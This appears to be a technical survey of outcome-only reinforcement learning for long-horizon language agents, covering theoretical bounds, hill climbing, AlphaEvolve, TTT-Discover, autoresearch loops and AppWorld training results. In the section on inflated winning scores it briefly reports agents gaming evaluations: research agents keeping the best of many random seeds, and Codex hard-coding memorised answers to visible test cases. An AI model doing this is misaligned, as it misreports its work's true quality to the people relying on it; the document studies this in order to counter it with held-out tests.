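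An agent in Accelerate Bench can rerun the public test after each edit and undo a bad one, so multiplying its step reliabilities would badly underestimate its chance of success. An agent can also prevent errors by drawing several candidates for each step and following the majority, a method analysed in Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026). With three independent candidates, a 5% error rate per step falls to about 0.7%, and 23% of 200-step attempts succeed. But candidates from the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In Guo's example of a 12-step regulatory question, the theoretical failure rate with three candidates is at most 3.2%, but the measured rate is about 4.7%.

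The speed of training also depends on the model's starting success rate. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study a simplified language model in which each prompt has exactly one correct response and training changes only the final layer. If the model produces that response with probability α before training, then training needs a number of scored attempts that grows roughly as 1/α. With a fixed learning rate, their bound also grows with the length of the response. Taking smaller steps when the gradient is large removes that factor, so length affects the bound only through α.

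When α is no better than guessing, the 1/α term grows exponentially with the length of the response. With two options per token, a 50-token response has 2^50 possibilities, or about 10^15. A checker that reports after each token whether the response is right so far reduces the search to a couple of tries per token. In the paper's simulations, responses with a starting probability near zero stayed there under outcome rewards and improved under token-by-token rewards. The example is a worst case for outcome training because only one response is right, whereas many different programs can be fast and correct. Token-by-token rewards also need a checker that can recognise a good beginning, and a speed test can't do that for a half-rewritten program.

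### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues give the strongest theoretical case that a final score can be enough. They study offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed collection of past attempts and can't make new ones. They assume the score is the sum of hidden rewards for each step, that each reward depends only on the state and the action, and that the total lies between 0 and 1.

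Their method finds step rewards that add up to the observed totals. Given a set of candidate reward functions r, it chooses the one that minimises

Σ over attempts of (r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

It does this on half the data, uses the result to fill in rewards for each step in the other half, and passes that half to any offline algorithm that needs step rewards. Suppose profiling and then rewriting a routine scores 0.5, profiling and then changing compiler flags scores 0.2, and guessing and then rewriting scores 0.4. If the contributions add up, guessing and then changing flags must score 0.1, although nobody has tried it. The data determine the totals but not how much each step is worth on its own.

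The method has to predict the scores of a new policy π, which may behave differently from the policy that produced the data. Jia and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in π's predicted average score is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of attempts, K is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures state-action coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often π takes that action in that state to how often the old policy did. Doubling the horizon requires eight times as many attempts to keep the bound the same, which is a large increase but much slower than exponential growth.

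Surprisingly, coverage of single steps is enough. Suppose an old policy chooses at random between two actions at each of 50 steps, there is only one state per step, and π always takes the first action. Then C is 2, because π takes that action twice as often as the old policy does. But π's complete sequence of actions is 2^50 times as likely under π as under the old policy, so the data will almost certainly not contain it.

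The proof works because different attempts pass through the same states. Suppose several openings lead to one state, and the same continuations follow. If the fitted rewards for one opening add up to 0.3 too much, the totals are correct only if the rewards for each continuation add up to 0.3 too little. The other openings share those continuations, so their rewards must also add up to 0.3 too much. The errors then cancel even for combinations of opening and continuation that are not in the data.

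Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the effect of missing step rewards more exactly. They find that learning from totals adds a factor of H, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid it. Their hard case has two actions and a fully predictable environment, so the extra factor comes entirely from compressing many rewards into one number. Their exponents aren't directly comparable with Jia and colleagues', because Ren and Xie let each step contribute up to 1 and the total reach H.

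Both results require the score to be a sum of per-step values. This condition fails for the edit that Liu and colleagues found almost useless until another change was in place, because no fixed value fits the edit both with and without that change. For the condition to hold, the state has to record whether the other change has been made.

Ren and Xie also examine an extreme form of interaction, where the score is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. They prove that an offline learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even with good state-action coverage. Having the state record whether every step so far has succeeded, and giving the reward at the end, would turn this score back into a sum but make coverage poor. Random data would almost never reach the later all-correct states, so C itself would be about 2^H.

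### When the state is the whole transcript

A language model usually chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far, so its state is the whole transcript. Two different openings therefore never lead to the same state, and the last state and action together identify the entire attempt. In the 50-step example, C rises from 2 to 2^50, and state-action coverage is no better than coverage of complete attempts.

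Jia and colleagues make this point themselves about direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They note that state-action coverage essentially reduces to whole-attempt coverage when each state contains all earlier tokens. Their theorem on outcome scores uses the same coefficient, so the limit applies there too. The theorem remains true, but its guarantee may be too weak to use. Learning from true step rewards also requires a number of attempts proportional to C in the worst case. If C is extremely large, both guarantees are useless, and their similarity is no evidence that outcome scores are enough for a language agent.

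The ratio stays manageable if the new policy remains close to the old one. If no action becomes more than 1% more likely, a 200-step attempt becomes at most about 7.3 times as likely. If the limit is 5%, it can become about 17,300 times as likely. Making small updates and collecting fresh attempts after each round therefore avoids much of the problem, although this is no longer learning from a fixed dataset.

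A shorter description of the state might also help. Many transcripts end with the same files and the same time remaining, which may be all that matters for the final score. But the argument about shared continuations also requires that the old policy acted on that description alone, and a language model that uses its record of failed edits does not. Ren and Xie mention a more flexible measure of coverage, which separates situations only as finely as the functions being learned can distinguish them. Under that measure, a reward model that treats similar transcripts alike might need far less data than the strict ratio suggests.

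### Advantages as step rewards

Jia and colleagues' other main result applies when the learner can restart the task from intermediate states. Take any reference policy μ. Its value V(s) is the average final score when μ continues from state s, and Q(s, a) is the average when the agent first takes action a and μ then continues. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose μ has a 40% chance of success at the start of an attempt. Profiling raises the chance to 55%, a bad edit lowers it to 25%, a repair raises it to 70%, and the final edit makes the program pass. The advantages are the changes in this chance at each step, which are +0.15, −0.30, +0.45 and +0.30. They add up to 0.60, which is the final score of 1 minus the initial 0.40. For any policy, the expected sum of advantages is its average score minus μ's average score, so the policy that maximises the expected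 sum also maximises the average score.

Using Q itself as the reward can go wrong because it rewards the agent at every step for being in a promising position. For example, a three-step task might have two routes. The cautious route succeeds 60% of the time whatever the agent does later. The ambitious route always succeeds if the agent makes the right final choice, but μ makes that choice only 20% of the time. The Q values are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 on the cautious route and 0.2, 0.2 and 1 on the ambitious one, so their sum is higher for the cautious route, at 1.8 against 1.4. The sum of advantages is higher for the ambitious route. Jia and colleagues prove that maximising Q can leave the agent's score below the best achievable by at least a third of the full range of scores.

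These advantages come from final results, so using them as step rewards still judges steps by outcomes, unlike process supervision that judges them on other grounds. Estimating them also takes a lot of agent time. Running ten continuations from each of 200 points in an eight-hour attempt, at an average of four hours each, would take 8,000 hours. Even then, an estimated success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, enough to hide the effect of most single steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) says the approach is impractical in robotics, where researchers can't reset the world at will. Errors in the estimates also bring back the coverage problem, because they matter most in states that the new policy visits often but the data rarely include.

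### When the learner has to explore

An agent in training makes new attempts, so it can seek out the data it lacks. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case, again assuming that the score is a sum of step rewards. To come within ε of the best achievable average score, their algorithm needs a number of attempts of order

C_cov × H³ / ε²

multiplied by a term for how rich the set of candidate functions is. C_cov, the coverability, is the best coverage that any single distribution of data could give for all the policies under consideration. It depends on the environment and those policies, whatever data the agent has collected. The bound is within about a factor of H of a comparable algorithm that sees every step reward.

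The algorithm looks for the most optimistic account of the task that fits the data. To test that account, it follows the resulting policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, repeating this for every h from 1 to H.

Rewards and values have to be fitted together, because fitting rewards first, as Jia and colleagues do, can fail here. In Chen and colleagues' example, the first step is worth 0.20, and the second step offers a choice between two actions worth 0.20 and 0.19. An agent could wrongly estimate that the first step is worth nothing and the two actions are worth 0.38 and 0.39. It would then keep choosing the second action and getting a total of 0.39, as it predicted, so it would never discover that the other action gives a total of 0.40.

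Chen and colleagues also construct two-step problems in which a learner that sees only the total reward needs exponentially more attempts than one that sees the reward for each step. The agent has to find a secret direction in d-dimensional space from a long list of candidates. The first reward rises as its guess gets closer, and the second falls by almost exactly the same amount. A learner that sees both rewards can find the direction in about d²/ε² attempts. But the total is 2/3 for every wrong guess and slightly higher for the right one, so a learner that sees only the total has to try the candidates one by one, and their number grows exponentially with d.

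This result is consistent with the paper's bound, which depends on coverability (C_cov). In the hard problems, each guess leads to a different state, and no single distribution of data can cover exponentially many states well. C_cov must therefore be exponentially large too, though this is an inference from the construction. A learner that sees step rewards avoids the problem because the rewards follow a simple pattern, so it can draw conclusions about states it has never visited. Adding the two rewards together hides that pattern.

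| Result | Setting | Cost of seeing only the outcome | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Fixed data; score is a sum | At most polynomial in H | Good state-action coverage |
| Ren and Xie | Fixed data; score is a sum | One extra factor of H | Good state-action coverage |
| Ren and Xie | Fixed data; every step must succeed | Up to about 2^H attempts | Score is not a sum |
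| Chen and colleagues | Exploration; score is a sum | About one factor of H | Low coverability |
| Chen and colleagues | Exploration; two steps, d dimensions | Exponential in d | Only step rewards reveal the pattern |
| Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu | Token-by-token responses | Up to exponential in length | Starting model almost never succeeds |

The results showing that totals are nearly as good as step rewards apply when a modest amount of data can cover the possible states. A language agent's full transcript can take far too many forms for that, so the agent has to generalise from patterns, and the theory no longer guarantees that totals are nearly as good. The theory also doesn't show that ordinary tasks are hard. Chen and colleagues designed their two rewards to cancel, and real tasks may contain nothing similar.

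The results about sums all compare a learner that sees only the total with one that also sees the true reward for each step. Many long tasks have no true step rewards. For example, when an agent speeds up a program, the hidden verifier measures only the finished version, so a person who scores the steps is giving an opinion about what will help. That opinion may speed up learning, but it can also be wrong, and the theorems do not cover that risk.

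### A claimed n/log n advantage

Guo's thesis claims that for chains of n reasoning steps, learning from final answers takes n/log n times as many examples as learning from step labels, or about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. This would not contradict Jia and colleagues, whose comparison ignores polynomial factors in the horizon.

The claim is about training a verifier, a model that judges whether a finished chain is correct. Guo says the result "transfers directly" to reinforcement learning, but gives no separate argument for this. An agent in training also has to find good attempts, and its training data change as it improves.

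The theorem also assumes "chain non-redundancy", meaning that two models in the class give the same distribution of final answers but reason differently. Guo presents this condition as both necessary and sufficient for the gap. However, it requires only one such pair, while the argument for the lower bound uses a family of n models, each with its weakness at a different step.

The bounds stated in the thesis don't give the ratio either. With T training examples of n steps each, the thesis gives an upper bound on the error of d × n × log(T/n) / T with step labels, and a lower bound of d × n × log T / T with final answers only, where d measures the complexity of the class. The two bounds differ only in the logarithm. For 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the second is about 1.5 times the first.

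Guo reports an experiment on mathematics problems in which training on final answers needed 4.8 times as many examples as training on step labels. The predicted ratio was 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for mislabelled steps. This is some evidence that step labels help to train verifiers. But the chains averaged 14.3 steps, and a formula such as n^0.6, where n is the number of steps, would fit just as well at that length, so the result can't confirm how the advantage grows on longer tasks.

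## How training on an outcome differs from hill climbing

Outcome-only training raises a score by trial and error, so people sometimes call it hill climbing. In the strict sense, hill climbing is a simpler method that works on one solution at a time:

1. Start with any candidate solution and score it.
2. Change the candidate slightly and score the new version.
3. Keep the new version if its score is higher. Otherwise, go back to the old one.
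4. Repeat until no small change raises the score.

Suppose the candidates are eight positions in a row, and a small change is a move of one place to the left or right.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The algorithm starts at position 1 and moves to position 2, then to position 3, which scores 4. Both neighbours of position 3 score lower, so the algorithm stops there. The best score is 9, at position 8, but reaching it requires going through positions 4 and 5, which score 2 and 1. Position 3 is a local optimum, meaning that it scores higher than its neighbours but is not the best position overall.

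Whether a solution is a local optimum depends on which changes count as small. If the algorithm could move up to three places at a time, it would jump from position 3 to position 6 and carry on to position 8. A language model that rewrites a whole routine makes similarly large jumps, so it can escape from programs where a tool that only adjusts compiler flags would get stuck. Real code still has valleys, where an edit is almost useless until another change is in place. Liu and colleagues found an edit like this, which is easy to discard if timing measurements are noisy.

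### Getting past a local optimum

The simplest remedy is to restart from a random position. If the algorithm always moves to the better neighbour, it ends at position 3 when it starts at positions 1 to 4, and at position 8 when it starts at positions 5 to 8. One random start therefore finds the best solution half the time, and five starts find it 97% of the time. Restarts help much less when few starting points lead to the best solution. If only one in 1,000 did, five starts would find it 0.5% of the time.

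Another remedy is to sometimes accept a worse candidate. Simulated annealing accepts a drop of d points with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, it accepts the move from position 3 to position 4 about 14% of the time and the next move, to position 5, about 37% of the time, so it accepts both about 5% of the time. Going back from position 8 to position 5 loses eight points, which it accepts about 0.03% of the time. The search therefore leaves the low hill much more easily than the high one, and in a long run at this temperature it spends about 72% of its time at position 8.

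A population of candidates can explore several hills at once, but only if weak candidates survive long enough. Position 5 is tied for the lowest score and is one step from the higher hill. If the population has room for only one of the candidates at positions 3 and 5, keeping the one with the higher score discards the more promising one. Designers therefore often reserve places for different kinds of solution. Here they could keep the best candidate from positions 1 to 4 and the best from positions 5 to 8, which would let the candidate at position 5 survive and climb.

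### Changing a policy instead of a solution

All of these methods change solutions. Outcome-only training changes the model that produces them.

| | Hill climbing | Outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One solution | The model's weights, and with them its policy |
| What remains afterwards | A finished solution | A model that can attempt new tasks |
| Information used in each step | Whether one score is higher than another | How far each score in a batch is from the average, and which actions led to it |
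| What counts | The best candidate | The average attempt |
| A temporary loss | The algorithm undoes it | It costs nothing if the final score is high |

Hill climbing on one program produces a faster version of that program, and work on the next one starts from nothing, whereas training produces a model that may be better at speeding up programs it wasn't trained on. Sometimes a finished solution is more useful than a trained model. For assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, Google DeepMind preferred a short formula found by AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning, because the formula performed better and was easier to understand, debug and deploy.

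Ranking models by average score can give the opposite order from ranking them by best score. Suppose one model always produces a program that scores 0.5, while another scores 0 on 99 attempts out of 100 and 0.9 on the other. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.009, so outcome-only training favours the first model's behaviour. Someone who needs one fast program and can run a few hundred attempts would do better with the second.

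Training on an outcome differs most clearly from hill climbing when the score has to fall before it can rise. Suppose an agent starts at position 1, makes seven moves, and receives a score only for where it ends. If it moves right every time, it passes through positions worth 4, 2 and 1 on the way to one worth 9. Training then makes all seven moves more likely, including the two that led to lower-scoring positions. Similarly, a programming agent can spend an hour reorganising code while the program doesn't compile, whereas hill climbing would undo the first edit that broke it.

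### Training is a local search too

Policy-gradient training still searches locally, like hill climbing. It raises the average score in small steps, so it can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even when a very different policy would score far higher.

The eight positions show how this happens. Give the agent seven moves from position 1. On each move it goes right with probability p and otherwise stays where it is, and training can change only p. The average final score is then:

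| Probability of moving right (p) | 10% | 29% | 38% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.14 | 2.80 | 2.78 | 2.98 | 6.39 | 9.00 |

Training that starts at 10% and follows the exact gradient in small steps stops at about 29%, with an average score of 2.80. If it starts at 50%, it reaches 100% and a score of 9. The high score at position 8 adds almost nothing to the average of a policy at 10%, which gets there only once in ten million attempts, compared with once in 128 for a policy at 50%.

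Training can therefore get stuck, as it seems to have done when Si and colleagues' model settled on two easy ideas. But the hill climber had to accept a drop from 4 to 1, while the average score here dips by only about 0.03, and the random error in a finite batch of attempts could carry training across a dip that small. Losses during an attempt still carry no penalty of their own. An update also still changes behaviour the model will use on other tasks, whereas a better position in the row is useful only for this problem.

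### Systems between the two

Many recent systems combine features of both methods. The closest to pure hill climbing is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026. In it, a coding agent repeatedly edits one file, which trains a small language model. After each edit, the agent trains the model for five minutes and measures its error on text it was not trained on. The agent keeps the edit if the error falls and discards it otherwise. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. *RoboPhD* (2026) describes the process as a single session of greedy keep-or-discard decisions.

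In two days, Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%, according to *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026). Critics replied that AutoML, the automated tuning of machine-learning systems, had worked this way for years. Karpathy answered that one such method, neural architecture search, was far weaker than his agent, which can write any code and learn from earlier experiments.

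*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with classical methods on Karpathy's task. Each of the nine methods had 24 hours of GPU time, and the researchers repeated every run three times. The starting error was about 0.991 bits per byte. An agent that could change only 14 settings lowered it to 0.9904, while random search reached 0.9873. The agent made very small changes and soon settled in a narrow region, much as the hill climber did at position 3.

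Agents did better when they could edit the code freely. One reached 0.9814 using a 27-billion-parameter open model, and another reached 0.9770 using Claude Opus 4.6. The best classical method reached 0.9768, which differs from the Opus result by far less than the variation between runs. Karpathy was right that freedom to write code matters, but with these models it only brought the Opus agent level with classical methods. Newer models may do better.

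CMA-ES, one of the classical methods, resembles policy training because it changes a distribution. It draws settings from a multidimensional bell curve, then moves and reshapes the curve towards the settings that scored well. Its users, however, want a single set of settings at the end. The best result in the study, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 could see the state of the CMA-ES search and override its proposals in 30% of trials.

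AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs instead of following a single path. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares its loop to natural selection. The user supplies a starting program and the evaluator. Each round, AlphaEvolve draws one program from its database as a parent and others as inspiration, then asks a Gemini 2.0 model for an edit. The database design draws on the older ideas of letting separate populations develop side by side and keeping the best candidate of each kind. A program that scores below the best so far can therefore still be the parent of a better one.

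Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known methods for multiplying matrices of 14 sizes. For two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that needs 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the approach based on Strassen's 1969 algorithm. AlphaEvolve made the changes to the program that found these methods over 15 successive mutations. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Its scheduling formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources across all of Google's data centres. When the researchers removed the population and gave the model the same starting program every time, results were markedly worse on both problems they tested.

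Unlike AlphaEvolve, TTT-Discover changes the model's weights, but only to solve one problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) starts with the open model gpt-oss-120b and updates it 50 times. Each update uses 512 attempts in eight groups of 64, and each group builds on one solution chosen from a store of earlier ones. A full run costs about $500. The trained model is only a way to find one excellent solution, so its average score can be very low as long as it beats the record once.

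They therefore replace the average score with an objective that favours the best attempts. An attempt with score R receives the weight

w = e^(βR) / average of e^(βR) over attempts from the same starting solution

and its actions become more likely if w is above 1 and less likely if it is below (leaving aside a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour). A larger β concentrates the reward on the top scores. For the four attempts at speeding up a program that scored 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, β = 5 gives values of w − 1 of −0.96, −0.90, −0.54 and +2.40. The twofold speed-up, which scored 0.5, was above average and would be reinforced by GRPO. Here it becomes less likely, because it is so far behind the tenfold one. TTT-Discover adjusts β as it goes, since a large value makes early training unstable and a small one gives too little signal later on.

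To choose which earlier solution s to build on, the system ranks the stored solutions by

Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + N) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best score reached so far from s, and P(s) is higher for solutions that themselves scored well. N is the total number of times the system has built on any solution, n(s) is the number of times it has built on s or its descendants, and c controls how much the system explores. A mediocre solution that the system has rarely built on can therefore rank above a good one that it has built on many times.

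In a past competition to write code for graphics chips, TTT-Discover's best program took 1,161 microseconds on one chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. TTT-Discover also improved AlphaEvolve's bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876, where lower is better. However, AlphaEvolve still has the better bound for a second inequality, and the best human program did better in another chip competition, though not by a statistically significant margin.

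Yuksekgonul and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. These are the best times, in microseconds, for the first chip competition, measured with their own timing setup:

| | Always start from the original program | Build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No weight updates | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Updates that favour the average | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Updates that favour the best | 5,274 | 1,203 |

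Reusing earlier solutions made the largest difference. Updating the weights barely helped without reuse, and even with it, updates meant to raise the average score gained only 4%. The large gain came from combining reuse with an objective that favours the best attempts. These results come from one run per setting on one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say more tuning could improve the weaker versions. Still, the results fit the argument that ordinary outcome-only training optimises the wrong thing when someone wants a single record-breaking solution.

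Updating a large model for every problem takes a lot of compute. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) therefore trains only the small model that suggests high-level changes, not the much larger one that writes the solutions.

### When following the score leads the wrong way

The classic evidence that an objective can mislead a search comes from Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version favoured networks whose robot finished close to the goal. The other, called novelty search, ignored the goal and favoured networks whose robot finished far from where earlier robots had finished. In a hard maze, the first version found a solution in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39 of 40. The maze had dead ends near the goal and the real route began by leading away from it, so robots that headed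 straight for the goal got stuck. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked further than those selected for walking distance.

The networks are policies and the distance to the goal is an outcome score, so this experiment is relevant to training as well as search. Each robot could move away from the goal during its run. The search failed because a robot whose network had learned only the first half of the right route finished further from the goal, and so scored worse, than one that drove into a dead end.

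The usual reply is that how well hill climbing works depends on the landscape, meaning how scores are arranged among neighbouring candidates. In an easier maze, Lehman and Stanley's goal-based search also worked, though more slowly than novelty search. When they opened the outer wall, novelty search lost its advantage because robots could finish in endlessly many new places outside the maze. Some landscapes suit hill climbing well. If a program has 20 independent settings that each either help or hurt, hill climbing can try each one once and find the best of about a million combinations. A search that only looks for new combinations might have to try a large share of them.

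Recent systems support this reply. Ferreira and colleagues found that avoiding out-of-memory failures mattered more than diversity. Random search spread its trials most widely in their experiment, but 56% of them ran out of memory. In the chip competition, Yuksekgonul and colleagues still got a 1,329-microsecond program using a simpler rule for choosing earlier solutions, with less careful exploration. In early experiments on other problems, though, a lack of exploration hurt results more.

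People can also change the landscape by choosing a different score. Google DeepMind found that scoring programs on several measures often improved the result on the one measure that mattered, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied ideas. But finding a good landscape can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that guided it towards valid solutions.

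### Why the winning score is usually too high

Even in a helpful landscape, picking the highest score exaggerates how good the winner is. Suppose 100 programs are equally fast, and each measured score equals the true score plus a random error drawn from a bell curve. For N such programs, the winner's expected error, in standard deviations, is

∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the density of the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. The formula averages over the cases where one error equals x and the other N − 1 are smaller. The result is about 1.5 for 10 programs, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. If every program really scores 0.50 and the standard deviation of the error is 0.02, the best of 100 will appear to score about 0.55, and the best of 1,000 about 0.565.

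A loop that keeps an edit whenever the score improves accumulates the same error gradually. Suppose an agent makes 700 useless edits and keeps each one whose measured score beats the best so far. The nth measurement has a 1/n chance of being the highest so far by luck, so the agent will keep about six edits on average, and the final recorded score will be about 3.1 standard deviations too high. Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, and they also helped a larger model, so luck is unlikely to explain them all. An agent can also exploit luck by trying many random seeds and keeping the best run, as some of Anthropic's research agents did.

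A held-out test corrects the inflation by scoring the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it. The new error is unrelated to the old one and averages zero, so the program that appeared to score 0.55 will score 0.50 on average. The held-out test also shows when a program works well only on the original inputs, which rerunning the original tests would not. The correction works only if nobody uses the held-out result to choose again. Measuring 100 programs on the held-out data and reporting the best score would inflate the result again. The validation text in autoresearch is therefore not a held-out test, because the agent checks the error on it after every edit.

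Google DeepMind searched for faster matrix code using half of the input sizes it had collected and tested the result on the other half. It tested the scheduling formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, then confirmed the gain in its data centres. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained on one biological dataset and reported results on two others. Their method for removing noise from gene measurements scored 0.71 and 0.73 on these, against 0.64 for the best existing method on each. Their Erdős bound needs no test on separate data because anyone can calculate it exactly from the construction, so a bound can't be selected because random error made it look better.

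*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a keep-if-better loop run with and without a held-out test. The agents had to identify recited Quran verses from error-prone automatic transcripts. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each made three runs of up to an hour. In the first study, the agents could see all the test cases. Claude's average error was 0.078 and Codex's was 0.007, but the Codex programs contained 19 to 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, largely memorised answers to individual cases. Two of these programs scored better than the official answers, which had an error of 0.008 because two cases were labelled inconsistently.

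For the second study, the researchers added a held-out test, told the agents about it, stopped showing the expected answers after failures, and prevented the agents from reading one another's work. The memorised answers disappeared, and so did the gap between the agents' scores on the visible cases. On the held-out cases, Codex was better at the main task, with an error of 0.085 against Claude's 0.121, although it failed to reject one recording that was not a recitation. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement in behaviour came from the held-out test. The held-out scores show that Codex had also written a good general method, which the first study's scores could not separate from the memorised answers.

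## Experiments that train agents on the final outcome alone

Theory doesn't settle whether a language agent can learn a long task from final scores, because the guarantees weaken when the agent's state is its whole transcript. Many researchers doubt that it can. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,547 papers for *The Horizon Gap* (2026) and found a common pattern in which a single reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and researchers respond by adding feedback on individual steps. It takes experiments to find out whether that feedback is necessary, and several of them use the same benchmark, AppWorld.

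### AppWorld and LOOP

AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, including email, payments and shopping. An agent operates them by writing Python code that can call 457 functions. In one task, the user owes Alice and Bob money for a trip to Maui and asks the agent to pay whatever they requested by text message. The agent has to find the messages, work out which of two Alices sent the hotel bill, calculate a third of $330 and send her $110. Once it finishes, hidden tests check that the requested changes happened, that nothing else changed and that any answer it gave is correct. The second check catches side effects, such as also paying the wrong Alice.

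Developers can train on 90 tasks. The normal test set has 168 other tasks, and the challenge set has 417, which need more complex sequences of actions and involve applications that don't appear in training. The percentages below are the share of tasks on which every test passes, on the normal set unless stated otherwise.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using an algorithm called LOOP. The model made six attempts at each task, each with up to 40 turns, where a turn is one message from the agent and the environment's response. The outcome score was the fraction of tests that the final state passed. Training raised the success rate from 39.2% to 71.3% on AppWorld's normal set and from 21.0% to 45.7% on its challenge set. OpenAI's o1, which had no training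 on AppWorld, scored 61.9% and 36.7%. Training the same Qwen model to imitate the benchmark's own solutions lowered its success rate to 6.2%.

LOOP scored only final states, but training also changed how the agent worked. It looked up documentation about 1.6 times as often and gave up after a failed function call about a third as often. Words such as "assuming" became about 30 times rarer in its reasoning. Before training, it often treated the user's payment contacts as their roommates, while the trained agent looked the roommates up in the phone application. The trained agent still varied its approach. In 100 attempts at one task, 98 succeeded, using 94 different sequences of function calls.

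LOOP's training set left out the hardest of AppWorld's three difficulty levels, which reduced it to 72 tasks. Pu and colleagues report that earlier researchers had found such hard tasks harmful to training, but argue that the tasks only seemed harmful because the agent made too few attempts at each one.

### Making enough attempts to find a success

Pu and colleagues use an all-or-nothing score: 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. With this score, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. Suppose each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p. They all succeed with probability p^n and all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Any other result is a mixture, so the chance of a useful group is

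1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05, this is 34% for a group of 8 and 81% for a group of 32.

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| 1% | 8% | 27% | 72% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 8% | 27% | 72% |

Groups that mix successes and failures disappear at both ends of the table, because the hard tasks produce only failures early in training and the easy ones produce only successes later. Pu and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the model's success rate p on the hardest tasks before training and using it to choose the group size n. When p is small, n must be at least ln(1 − τ)/ln(1 − p) for a group to be mixed with probability τ. An 80% chance requires 32 attempts when p is 5%, about 160 when it is 1%, and about 1,600 when it is 0.1%.

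This is a good reason to make more attempts at hard tasks, but not to put them all in one group. Four groups of 8 also contain 32 attempts, and when p is 5%, the chance that at least one group is mixed is again 81%. The formula also doesn't fully explain LOOP's trouble with hard tasks. LOOP gave partial credit, so it could still learn from six failed attempts if their scores differed.

### CANOPY

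Pu and colleagues call their method CANOPY. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on all 90 tasks, including the hardest. In each of 90 rounds, the model made 32 attempts at every task, or 259,200 in total. An attempt could last up to 50 turns and contain up to about 32,000 tokens, with no separate limit on how much the model could write in one turn. The run took 42 hours on 64 graphics processors.

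The rest of the method is meant to stop the model from drifting into a narrow set of behaviours as it trains repeatedly on the same 90 tasks. Training uses each batch of attempts for one update and then discards it, so the model always learns from its current behaviour. A small penalty discourages large changes from the original model's probabilities. The update also gives equal weight to every token the agent wrote. Averaging within each attempt first would give a token in a 20,000-token attempt a tenth of the weight of one in a 2,000-token attempt, so the model would learn less from the long attempts in which it recovered from mistakes.

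The simulated applications had to be reliable too. An attempt scores 0 whether the agent writes an infinite loop or the server crashes. CANOPY excludes attempts when the server software reports that it caused the failure. Similar training runs levelled off near 47% before Pu and colleagues fixed the environment and reached 73–74% afterwards. An unreliable scorer can therefore make outcome-only training look much weaker than it is.

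| Model and limit on each attempt | Normal set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 100 turns | 32.4% | 19.7% |
| CANOPY, 50 turns | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| CANOPY, 100 turns | 83.2% | 66.1% |

These figures are averages over four evaluation runs. The original model scored 22.8% on the normal set with the 50-turn limit, so training added 56.7 points. A single run of CANOPY with the larger limit scored 86.9%, which put it at the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, run as a plain agent without training on AppWorld, scored 83.9%. Systems that added other components to Claude models scored higher. The best of them scored 98.2%, but it worked on related tasks together and could debug its solutions during the test.

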